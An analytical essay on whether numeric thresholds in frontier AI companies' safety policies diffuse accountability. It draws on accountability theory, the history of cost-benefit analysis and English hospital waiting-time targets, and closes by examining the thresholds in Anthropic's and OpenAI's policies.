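# Do numeric risk thresholds in frontier AI safety policies diffuse accountability?

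## Frontier safety policies, kinds of threshold, and what accountability requires

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of these policies contain thresholds, which are points at which the company promises to add safeguards or to hold a model back until it has them. Some thresholds are written in words and others in numbers. Numeric thresholds are attractive because anyone can see whether 48 is less than 50. The worry is that they also let decision-makers attribute a decision to the number instead of taking responsibility for it.

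Suppose a company releases a model, and some months later a small group uses it to make a toxin that kills several hundred people. The company replies that the model tested below the threshold and that it followed its policy, which may well be true. It is still unclear who should answer for the release, because everyone involved can cite the threshold. One team wrote it two years earlier. Another ran the tests, perhaps with an outside firm checking part of the work. An executive signed off under a policy that the board had approved before the model existed. Without a threshold, though, critics would have had nothing definite to hold the company to, and the executive could have defended the release on almost any grounds.

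### The first policies and the Seoul commitment

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models now called METR. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) gave "clear expectations and accountability" as an aim. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level paired a description of dangerous capabilities with the security and release measures that a model at that level would need. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its ability to supply those measures. The policy addressed harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

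From the start, the company that released a model also tested it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted to "a temptation to make the tests too easy" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* (2023). Anthropic offered a procedural remedy. According to its announcement, the board had approved the policy and would have to approve any change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy has since changed considerably, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as in force from July 2026.

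At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. A company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so long as someone could assess whether a model had breached them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

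Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies are no longer purely voluntary, because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, and to describe in it how they define and assess their thresholds. In November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues examined the law in *Trust but Verify* (2026), California was still deciding how to implement it.

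*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, argues that setting thresholds "helps to create accountability for all actors", because without predefined limits, decisions about safeguards become ad hoc. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve policies and judged them "limited as accountability functions". To decide between these views, we need to know which kind of threshold is at issue and what accountability would consist of.

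### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider then has extra duties to test it, secure it and report serious incidents.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. Companies usually define it in words, such as the ability to significantly help a person with basic scientific training build a biological weapon. It can also include a number. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks.

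A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. The standard example is US aviation guidance, which holds that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that company policies typically do not set explicit quantitative risk thresholds. So when a company reports that a model is "below threshold", it is usually describing the model's abilities and has usually made no public estimate of the harm.

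Koessler and colleagues arrange the three measures in a chain of proxies. Training compute is a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. It is a loose proxy, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Capability is in turn a loose proxy for risk. A model's abilities make it useful to an attacker or dangerous by itself, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, who can get access, and how well prepared everyone else is. Two models with identical scores on a virology test carry different risks if anyone can use one of them but only vetted laboratories can use the other.

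The easier a threshold is to measure, the less directly it measures risk. A developer can forecast training compute before training begins and count it exactly afterwards. Capability has to be tested, and the result depends on how much effort the testers make. Risk can only be estimated, and for AI the estimates are still poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using compute as a first filter for models that need a closer look, capability as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk as the ideal standard, though not yet reliable enough to settle a decision alone.

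A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. It first sets the risk threshold, then maps the ways a model might lead to harm (a "risk model"), and then sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would pass the limit. Koessler and colleagues call this the indirect use of a risk threshold. In the direct use, which is common in other industries, someone estimates the risk of a particular activity and compares it with the limit before going ahead.

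The difference matters considerably for accountability because, under indirect use, the judgment about acceptable harm happens once, early, and out of sight of the people who later test the model. If the risk model assumed that a few dozen people a year would attempt an attack, but thousands do, the risk could be far above what the company meant to accept even if the testers make no mistakes and the model scores below the line. The mistake would belong to whoever supplied that estimate, who may have left the company by then.

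"Below the threshold" is ambiguous in another way too. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined a capability threshold for the experts they surveyed as one set by capabilities together with adequate mitigations, and noted that other people use the term for capabilities alone. In the toxin case, the company might mean that its model could not help make the toxin, or that the model could help but filters and account checks were supposed to stop it. The people who tested the model's abilities would have to answer for the first claim, and those who built and tested the safeguards for the second, so anyone questioning the company should find out early which claim it is making.

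### What accountability requires

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be checked, and it is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as a loose word of praise, close to openness or good conduct.

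Accountability requires explaining conduct to somebody in particular. Bovens therefore holds that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a company can publish a 200-page report that no one has the standing to question. The explanation must come after the conduct, so consulting the public about a threshold beforehand is participation rather than accountability, however valuable. The actor must also face possible consequences, such as a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose these itself. An ombudsman without power to punish can be effective if a parliament acts on the findings. Without possible consequences, Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information.

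Bovens had European public authorities in mind, and his scheme fits a private company less neatly. A company has no voters, but its board, regulators, courts, professional peers and the press could serve as forums. A policy being voluntary does not rule out accountability, since Bovens allows that an actor may take on the obligation itself, as with a voluntary audit.

The Seoul text meets little of this standard. One of its three headings is that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely, but under it the companies promise only to keep the other commitments by setting up internal governance and assigning roles and resources. Under a separate heading they promise public transparency, fuller disclosure to trusted actors such as their home governments, and an explanation of how, "if at all", outsiders take part. These promises cover informing and some explaining,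 but the text gives no outside body the job of questioning a company about a particular release and sets no consequence for a breach. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Many hands

Even a forum with real powers has to know whom to summon. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Bovens adds that the people involved change over time. They join a committee, adopt its habits, contribute a rule and leave before anyone applies it, so the organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A threshold that one team writes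 and its successors apply fits this description well.

Bovens writes that a forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Holding the organisation to account is simplest, and the law often does so. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts this but objects to blaming only the organisation, because it answers through its members anyway and blaming only the whole treats the careless and the careful alike. A leader who "takes responsibility" often suffers little for it, at least in politics, and the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible.

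Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people did skip the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, investigators may be unable to establish who caused the deaths in the toxin case but still able to find out who decided to test the model without the software tools an attacker would have had. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because competent managers should expect common kinds of error even if they could not foresee the particular one.

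He also shows how easily an official account can omit the people involved. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and its report described management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared". A reader who wanted to redesign the offices that had failed could not tell which ones they were. Similarly, "the model fell below the threshold" does not identify who set the threshold, who ran the test or who decided to release the model.

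Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) object, mainly on methodological grounds, that Thompson and others conclude too quickly that individual responsibility is missing. In later work, they distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" covers: a responsibility void, in which nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmented responsibility is much less worrying than a void if somebody can piece together who was responsible for what. For a threshold decision, this depends heavily on what the company wrote down at the time.

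### Three outcomes and five questions

A numeric threshold can leave responsibility concentrated, diffused, or shifted. Responsibility is concentrated when an identifiable person or small body has to explain the decision and can face consequences for getting it wrong. It is diffused when many people contributed to the decision and none of them can be made to answer for it. It is shifted when a party other than the decision-maker has to answer for the decision, such as a regulator who set the limit or an outside evaluator who supplied the estimate.

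Concentrating accountability can be unfair, since a company can nominate a scapegoat. Shifting it to another party is sometimes justified. If a legislature decides how much risk the public should bear, the legislature should answer for that choice, and the company should answer for whether it measured the risk honestly and stayed within the limit. Diffusion is harder to defend because it leaves nobody with a reason to take care.

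The same number can produce any of these results, depending on the arrangements around it. A threshold decision also has several actors where Bovens's definition has one, so it helps to put the question of who answers separately at each point:

1. Who chose the number? Any limit contains a view about how much harm is acceptable and for whose benefit. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how they reached theirs, so there should be an explanation to ask for.
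2. Who produced the estimate? It matters whether these people work for the executive who wants the release, and whether anyone else could repeat their work.
3. Who decided? A comparison between two numbers does not release a model. Some person or committee does, and may or may not have been free to refuse when the number allowed the release, or to proceed when it did not.
4. Who could object? An objector needs the relevant information in time and a right to a reply. A staff member, a director, an outside evaluator and a regulator have these to very different degrees.
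5. What followed if they were wrong? The consequence might be a fine, a dismissal, a forced withdrawal of the model or public embarrassment. If the only thing that followed was a new version of the policy, nobody in particular had to answer.

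## How numbers shield decision-makers and how they expose them

The worry that officials hide behind numbers is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from the historian of science Theodore Porter, who argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that a profession is more likely to start quantifying when outsiders distrust it than when it matures into a science. Unelected officials whose judgment powerful people question can easily be accused of favouritism. They can defend themselves with a calculation that any trained person could repeat, since the result does not seem to depend on who did it. Porter described quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide", and he called the authority that comes from following impersonal rules "mechanical objectivity".

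### The Army engineers and the French engineers

Porter's main American example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams, harbours and flood defences. In the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter relates that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study all the country's major river basins, and in 1936 it made cost-benefit analysis compulsory in the Corps's planning. The 1936 act in effect set a numeric threshold by requiring a project's estimated benefits to exceed its estimated costs.

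The disputes grew worse from about 1940, when utility companies, railroads and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation works, and its own cost-benefit analyses favoured irrigation much as the Corps's favoured flood control. *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book, adds that small and large farmers manipulated the competing analyses for their own ends. The agencies tried to ground their makeshift techniques in economic theory only after they had failed to negotiate common methods. The Corps's methods therefore became more rigorous because its opponents kept finding fault with them, and *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) accordingly treats cost-benefit analysis more as a response to distrust than as applied science.

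France had an older and more prestigious body of state engineers, the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées. Its members went from elite schools into secure positions in a centralised state. They also made calculations, and some did pioneering work on the economics of public works, but they could treat a calculation as one aid to judgment among several because fewer outsiders could demand to see how it was done. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* likewise states that elected politicians and other agencies could challenge the personal judgment of American engineers more easily than that of engineers in France or Britain. The difference is one of degree, since French engineers also came under political pressure over which railways the state should fund, as the blog Surfing Complexity points out in a review of Porter's book.

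Discretion can also shield decision-makers from scrutiny that a numeric rule would make possible. The French engineers could take account of local facts that a formula would miss, but hardly anyone could make them explain themselves. Victorian actuaries are a clearer example. After some British life insurers collected premiums for years and then collapsed, a parliamentary committee asked how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. Experienced actuaries from reputable firms testified that no formula could do it, because soundness depended on "judgment and discretion" and uniform rules might produce uniform errors. The argument was serious, but the people making it were also the ones a public rule would have exposed. Their profession also argued that too much openness would alarm the public, and it proposed that regulators and firms settle matters through private understandings.

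In an interview with the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter said that "there's certainly power in having the authority to deviate from the rules", and that public engineers and accountants often lacked the credibility to do it. He also defended rules, arguing that when a few people in a welfare office decide by their own sense of need, they tend to favour applicants who resemble them. A fixed rule gives other applicants some protection.

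Frontier safety policies seldom put a number on acceptable risk. If Porter is right, this suggests that AI companies have kept most of the discretion that the Corps lost. The companies may be right that nobody can yet estimate these risks well enough to justify a figure, and the actuaries may have been right too, but in both cases outsiders mostly have to trust the experts' judgment.

### Where the judgment goes

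A decision based on a calculation still involves judgment, and some of that judgment goes into converting different kinds of good and harm into a common unit. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines this kind of conversion. To compare a dam's benefits with its costs, someone has to put dollar values on irrigation, flood protection and flooded homes. The rest is arithmetic, so the contestable part is the choice of those values, which few people read. Espeland had seen a community refuse to make this conversion. In the 1970s the Bureau of Reclamation planned a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell Yavapai reservation, and the Yavapai would not put a price on their land.

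A risk threshold for AI needs similar conversions. If a company wants one limit to cover both deaths and economic damage, it has to decide how many dollars of damage count as much as one death. If the limit applies to expected harm (probability multiplied by severity), the company has also decided that a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is no worse than one certain death, and many people would disagree. Stating these conversions openly lets people dispute them. This is an advantage over a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", which may hide the same trade-off or hide that nobody considered one.

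Checking can also hide judgment. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that modern auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. He called audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without giving them much information about the work. Mennicken and Salais (2022), in *The New Politics of Numbers*, connect the spread of such checks with attempts to make elusive things, such as quality, auditable. With a safety threshold, an auditor could confirm that the company produced an estimate, that the right committee received it, and that it was below the limit, even if the estimate was worthless.

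Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that officials have good reason to care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters and newspapers react more strongly to failures than to successes. He sorted their methods into three groups: managing how the story looks, handing the decision to someone else, and choosing ways of working that leave little to blame them for. Following a protocol belongs in the last group. An executive who overrides a favourable test result and delays a launch has made a personal decision and may have to defend it, whereas one who goes along with the result has not obviously decided anything. Hood and Rothstein had already posed the choice in the subtitle of *Risk regulation under pressure* (2001), "problem solving or blame shifting?".

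Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, apply similar reasoning to regulators. They distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator's own standing. Demands for openness increase institutional risks by exposing that regulation never prevents all harm. Describing the whole task in terms of risk then becomes attractive, because a regulator that promised to keep risk below a stated level may have kept its promise even when someone dies, whereas one that promised safety has failed. Rothstein (2006), in *Colonised by Risk*, attributes the current preoccupation with risk more to new problems in regulation than to new problems in society.

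This is partly candour, because nobody can eliminate all harm. Rothstein, Borraz and Huber (2013), in *Risk and the limits of governance*, note that risk-based methods start from this premise and help officials decide where to spend limited resources. These methods also rationalise the limits of what anyone should expect from the regulator. They suit some countries better than others; Rothstein reports, for example, that they fit poorly with Germany's legalistic policy culture.

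When catastrophes are rare, a company can use a stated risk level to excuse almost anything unless people are careful about what a catastrophe shows. Suppose a company accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and estimates that it is just within this limit, but the true chance is one in 100. Five years without a catastrophe would still be about 95% likely, compared with 99.5% if the estimate had been right, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the estimators did their job. A catastrophe in those five years would be much stronger evidence against the estimate, because it is nearly ten times as likely if the estimate was wrong by this much. If one happens, it is not enough for the company to respond that "we always said there was a small chance", and somebody should have to explain how they arrived at the estimate.

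### What English hospitals did when jobs depended on the figures

The argument so far rests mostly on theory and history. The English health service provides better evidence, because in the early 2000s the government tied its managers' careers to published numbers and neighbouring countries did not, so researchers could compare the results.

In 2000 the government announced that the longest permitted wait for non-emergency hospital admission would fall in stages from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also condensed about 50 kinds of target into a yearly rating for each health-service organisation, eventually from zero to three stars. Managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, and managers of successful ones gained more freedom to run their hospitals. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared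 it with Soviet planning.

The ambulance figures let us separate the effect of having a target from the effect of having to answer for it. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target then became a key part of the star ratings, with the threshold unchanged, and by the end of 2002–03 the worst service reached nearly 70%. Emergency departments improved similarly, with the share of patients who spent more than four hours there falling from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

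England's waiting times might have fallen anyway. To test this, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared how waiting lists changed before and after the policy in England and in Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime. The share of English patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. In a second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the average wait fell by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55. Admissions rose by 11%, so hospitals had not shortened waits by treating fewer people. The researchers also found no decline in the quality of care, and deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative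 to Scotland.

This result strongly supports the view that numbers can make people answerable, but it does not show that numbers work without sanctions. Propper and colleagues say their method cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the threat to managers' jobs and the closer attention to individual hospitals, because all three began at the same time.

The same pressure corrupted some of the figures. The official inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should tail off unevenly as response times get longer. Some services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. The definitions also left room for discretion. Some services logged fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as life-threatening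 and others more than 50%, and they did not all start timing at the same point.

Bevan and Hood describe the methods hospitals used to meet their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. Another target required a hospital to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and staff turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways. In the worst example they give, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

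Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reported meeting its target, the ministry could not tell whether all was well, whether the hospital had neglected what wasn't measured, whether it had met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or whether it had missed the target and altered the data. A company's statement that a model is "below the threshold" leaves the same four possibilities open.

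The overall damage from the gaming is unclear. Bevan and Hood thought nobody could say how far the improvements were genuine. Propper and colleagues were more positive. Their second study found that hospitals under more pressure from the waiting-list target did suspend or remove more patients from the list, but waits did not bunch just under the limit, and urgent cases did not seem to lose their place. They admit that their measures of quality were crude and covered only people whom hospitals treated. Those measures would miss anyone who was removed from the list and never treated.

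The difference between the ambulance spike and the smoother waiting lists probably comes largely from the design of the two limits. The eight-minute limit stayed fixed, but the waiting-list limit became stricter every year, so a manager who let patients pile up just below one year's maximum would be in trouble the next. Hospitals also had several years to reorganise under the published timetable, and the government gave them more money.

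### When outsiders can use the figure

The English data also show how a number can expose the people who publish it. Nobody could have found the eight-minute spike if the services had only promised to respond promptly. The hospitals' figure for 2004–05 was also precise enough to be contradicted by an independent survey. Officially, hospitals saw 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

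Scotland is an even better example. Its government set a 12-month maximum wait and appeared to have met it. But Scottish hospitals gave special codes to some patients, including those who had deferred treatment or whose cases the hospitals judged to be of low clinical priority, and the published statistics left these patients out. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. When Propper and colleagues added back the coded patients whose waiting times were known, they found that Scotland had not met its limit by the English rules. They needed unpublished data to do this. A reader with only the published figures would have wrongly concluded that Scotland was doing better than England.

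Numbers can serve people outside government more generally. Mennicken and Salais complain that recent work on quantification has often overlooked its use in political mobilisation, and they cite French research on "statactivism", in which campaigners use statistics to challenge those in power. The railroads that attacked the Corps of Engineers were not an oppressed group, but numbers helped them in the same way. A forecast of how much cargo a canal will carry can turn out to be wrong, so it is easier to challenge than an engineer's feeling that the canal is worth building.

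Outsiders therefore need access to the inputs and the classifications, and somebody with the resources to check them. This was patchy even in England. Bevan and Hood found that the health service "groan[ed] under regulation and audit" while nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings. They called this the "audit hole" and suggested that it existed because ministers wanted to report success and had little to gain from looking closely. If this is right, the targets made hospital managers answerable to ministers while giving ministers a convenient answer for the public.

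An AI company's risk threshold is harder to check than a hospital's waiting-time target. Patients know roughly how long they waited, but nobody can tell from experience whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, so outsiders have to examine the reasoning behind the estimate instead of surveying people. Unlike AI companies, hospitals also did not set their own targets or decide what should happen to managers who missed them.

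### Answering for the process or for the result

When results take this long to arrive, people can only be held accountable in the meantime for how they made their decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews psychology experiments on whether this helps. In a typical study, participants make a judgment, and the experimenter tells a random half of them that they will have to justify it to someone. This improves their thinking mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion and expect an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and has not revealed its own view. Participants who know what the audience wants to hear tend to drift towards it, and those who have already committed themselves put much of their extra effort into defending what they did.

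The review also found that people generally did better when they expected to answer for their process rather than the outcome. In one experiment it draws on, which is especially relevant to thresholds, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked participants to play managers who had put money into a product that then did badly, and who had to decide how much more to invest. People in this position often keep investing in a failing product. Participants did so less when they expected to be evaluated on how they had decided, regardless of the result. Fixing a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the product missed it, also helped. In other experiments, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) had participants estimate probabilities. Those who expected to explain their method made better estimates, whereas warning participants that only accuracy would count did not help and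 sometimes made the estimates worse.

One plausible explanation is that accountability for results adds stress without telling people what to do differently. But the effect may depend on how soon people learn whether they were right. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time, though process accountability made people better at sharing their knowledge with others. Unlike most participants in the earlier studies, these forecasters could see whether their predictions came true and adjust.

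A company gets almost no such feedback on its estimates of catastrophic risk, though it can get some by predicting smaller things, such as how a model will score on a test. Its situation is therefore closer to that in the earlier experiments, which favours questioning estimators about their process. But when a limit is published, the estimators know exactly which answer would allow the release, and if their executives plainly want the release, they also know what their audience hopes to hear. Accountability worked badly in the laboratory under this condition. It would be better if someone with no stake in the release questioned the estimators, and if the estimators knew this before they started. A checklist filled in afterwards would probably do little. These are inferences from short tasks in which participants had little to lose, so they deserve only moderate weight when the decision involves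 a company's main product.

### Two predictions for a safety policy

We now have two rival predictions about what happens when a company puts a risk threshold into its safety policy. The shielding prediction, which draws on Porter, Power, Hood and Rothstein, is that the people involved will use the number as a substitute for reasons, and each will be able to point to it when something goes wrong. The exposure prediction, which draws on the waiting-time studies and on the Corps's experience with its critics, is that the number will be a specific claim that others can test, and somebody will have to explain the discrepancy when it fails. We would expect to find different things in the documents under each prediction.

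| Where to look | If the number shields people | If the number exposes them |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | It appears without a named author, or with reasons that would fit almost any figure | A named body adopts it and explains how much harm it accepts, and why |
| The estimate | The company gives one figure or a bare "below", and outsiders cannot rework it | The company gives a range, its assumptions and enough data for someone to reach a different answer |
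| Results close to the limit | They collect just below it, sometimes after a retest or a new definition | They fall on both sides, and some of them delay a release |
| The decision | The record cites the number | The record names who decided and gives their reasons, including what the number left out |
| Disagreement | Objectors have to show that the company broke its rules | Objectors can challenge the estimate itself and get a reply |
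| After a miss | The company changes the limit or the category, and nobody answers for the miss | An identifiable person explains it to a body that can impose a consequence |

If a company releases a model that scores far below the limit, both predictions fit, so the case does little to distinguish them. Bunching is also hard to detect, because an AI company makes only a handful of major releases, whereas the ambulance services recorded thousands of calls. The most informative cases are those in which the number was inconvenient, such as a result slightly over the limit just before a launch or an estimate that an outside evaluator thought too low. A release that the company held back although the number permitted it would also be informative, since it would show that someone was still exercising judgment and was prepared to defend it. We should also expect mixed cases. A threshold might make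 a testing team closely accountable for its measurements while the executives who chose the limit answer to nobody, much as the English targets put heavy pressure on hospital managers and little on ministers.

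## Reading a policy: which numbers it contains and what they govern

Frontier safety policies contain plenty of numbers, but Bengio and colleagues found that companies typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a factor of five, an 81-fold increase and a minimum of 200 employees. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains thousands of deaths and one-fifth of the time. Neither company uses any of these figures to limit how likely a catastrophe may be, so a company can comply with every number in its policy without saying how much risk it accepts.

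It helps to check which text is in force. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but it was still applying version 2 in September. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements in California and the EU and takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. If OpenAI says it followed its framework, it could mean either document.

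Each number in these policies describes tolerated harm, a model's capability, a test score or a procedure. The table also includes xAI, whose *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numeric limits on test results.

| Kind of number | Examples | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harm | Anthropic: none. OpenAI: a size for "severe harm", with no limit on its probability | Whether a harm was big enough to count, but not whether the risk of it was too high |
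| Model capability | Anthropic: models replace all research staff at a cost "within a factor of 5", or AI progress doubles. OpenAI: a new generation of model in one-fifth of the 2024 time | Whether the company has declared that it reached the level, and on what evidence |
| Test scores | Anthropic and OpenAI: no pass marks in their thresholds. xAI in 2025: fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions answered, and dishonesty in fewer than 1 in 2 cases | Whether the model passed, if outsiders can run the test |
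| Procedure | Anthropic: a report every three to six months, unredacted for at least 200 employees. OpenAI: a target of 30 minutes for safety alerts | Whether the company did what it promised on time, if outsiders can see it |

### Tolerated harm

A risk threshold limits both the size of a harm and its probability, but OpenAI specifies only the size. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It then promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. This definition is compatible with a yearly chance of one in 100 or one in a million.

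The size determines which harms the framework covers, and this could matter a great deal after an accident. In the toxin case, several hundred people died. Unless many more were gravely injured, OpenAI could reply that it did not design these thresholds to prevent harm of that size. It notes that its other safety measures cover smaller harms, so a critic would have to look to those measures instead.

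Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it adds that they must have the potential to cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. This comparison is much more informative than the word "catastrophic", but it doesn't specify how small the chance of such an event has to be.

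The 2025 versions of two other policies had the same gap. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, Google DeepMind tied several capability levels to additional expected harm at a severe scale, which is close to the language of a risk threshold, but it did not quantify that harm. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about, but it did not give a probability either.

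Anthropic decides case by case how much harm to accept. It publishes Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models, and in each one it must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. On its policy page, Anthropic described them as reports that "quantify risk". But it has not committed in advance to a level of risk that would be too high, so readers would have nothing to compare even a precise estimate to. They can still criticise the reasoning, but without such a limit they cannot show that the company exceeded it.

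### Model capability

Most of the thresholds in companies' policies are capability thresholds. METR noted that every policy in its original comparison, from August 2024, used them. Most are described only in words, but the ones for automated AI research contain some of the most specific numbers in the policies. These thresholds address the concern that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

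Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for up to $5 billion would presumably meet the threshold. This limit on price may be a sensible sign that research is about to speed up, but it can't be used to estimate how many people might be harmed.

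Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation. It defines doubling as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In its example, the computing power used for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress would mean roughly an 81-fold increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling progress is also different from making researchers twice as productive, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

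The factor of two is exact, but applying it takes a lot of judgment. Anthropic compares the actual pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling.

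According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR's two findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about speed, and its judgment of low risk was about harm.

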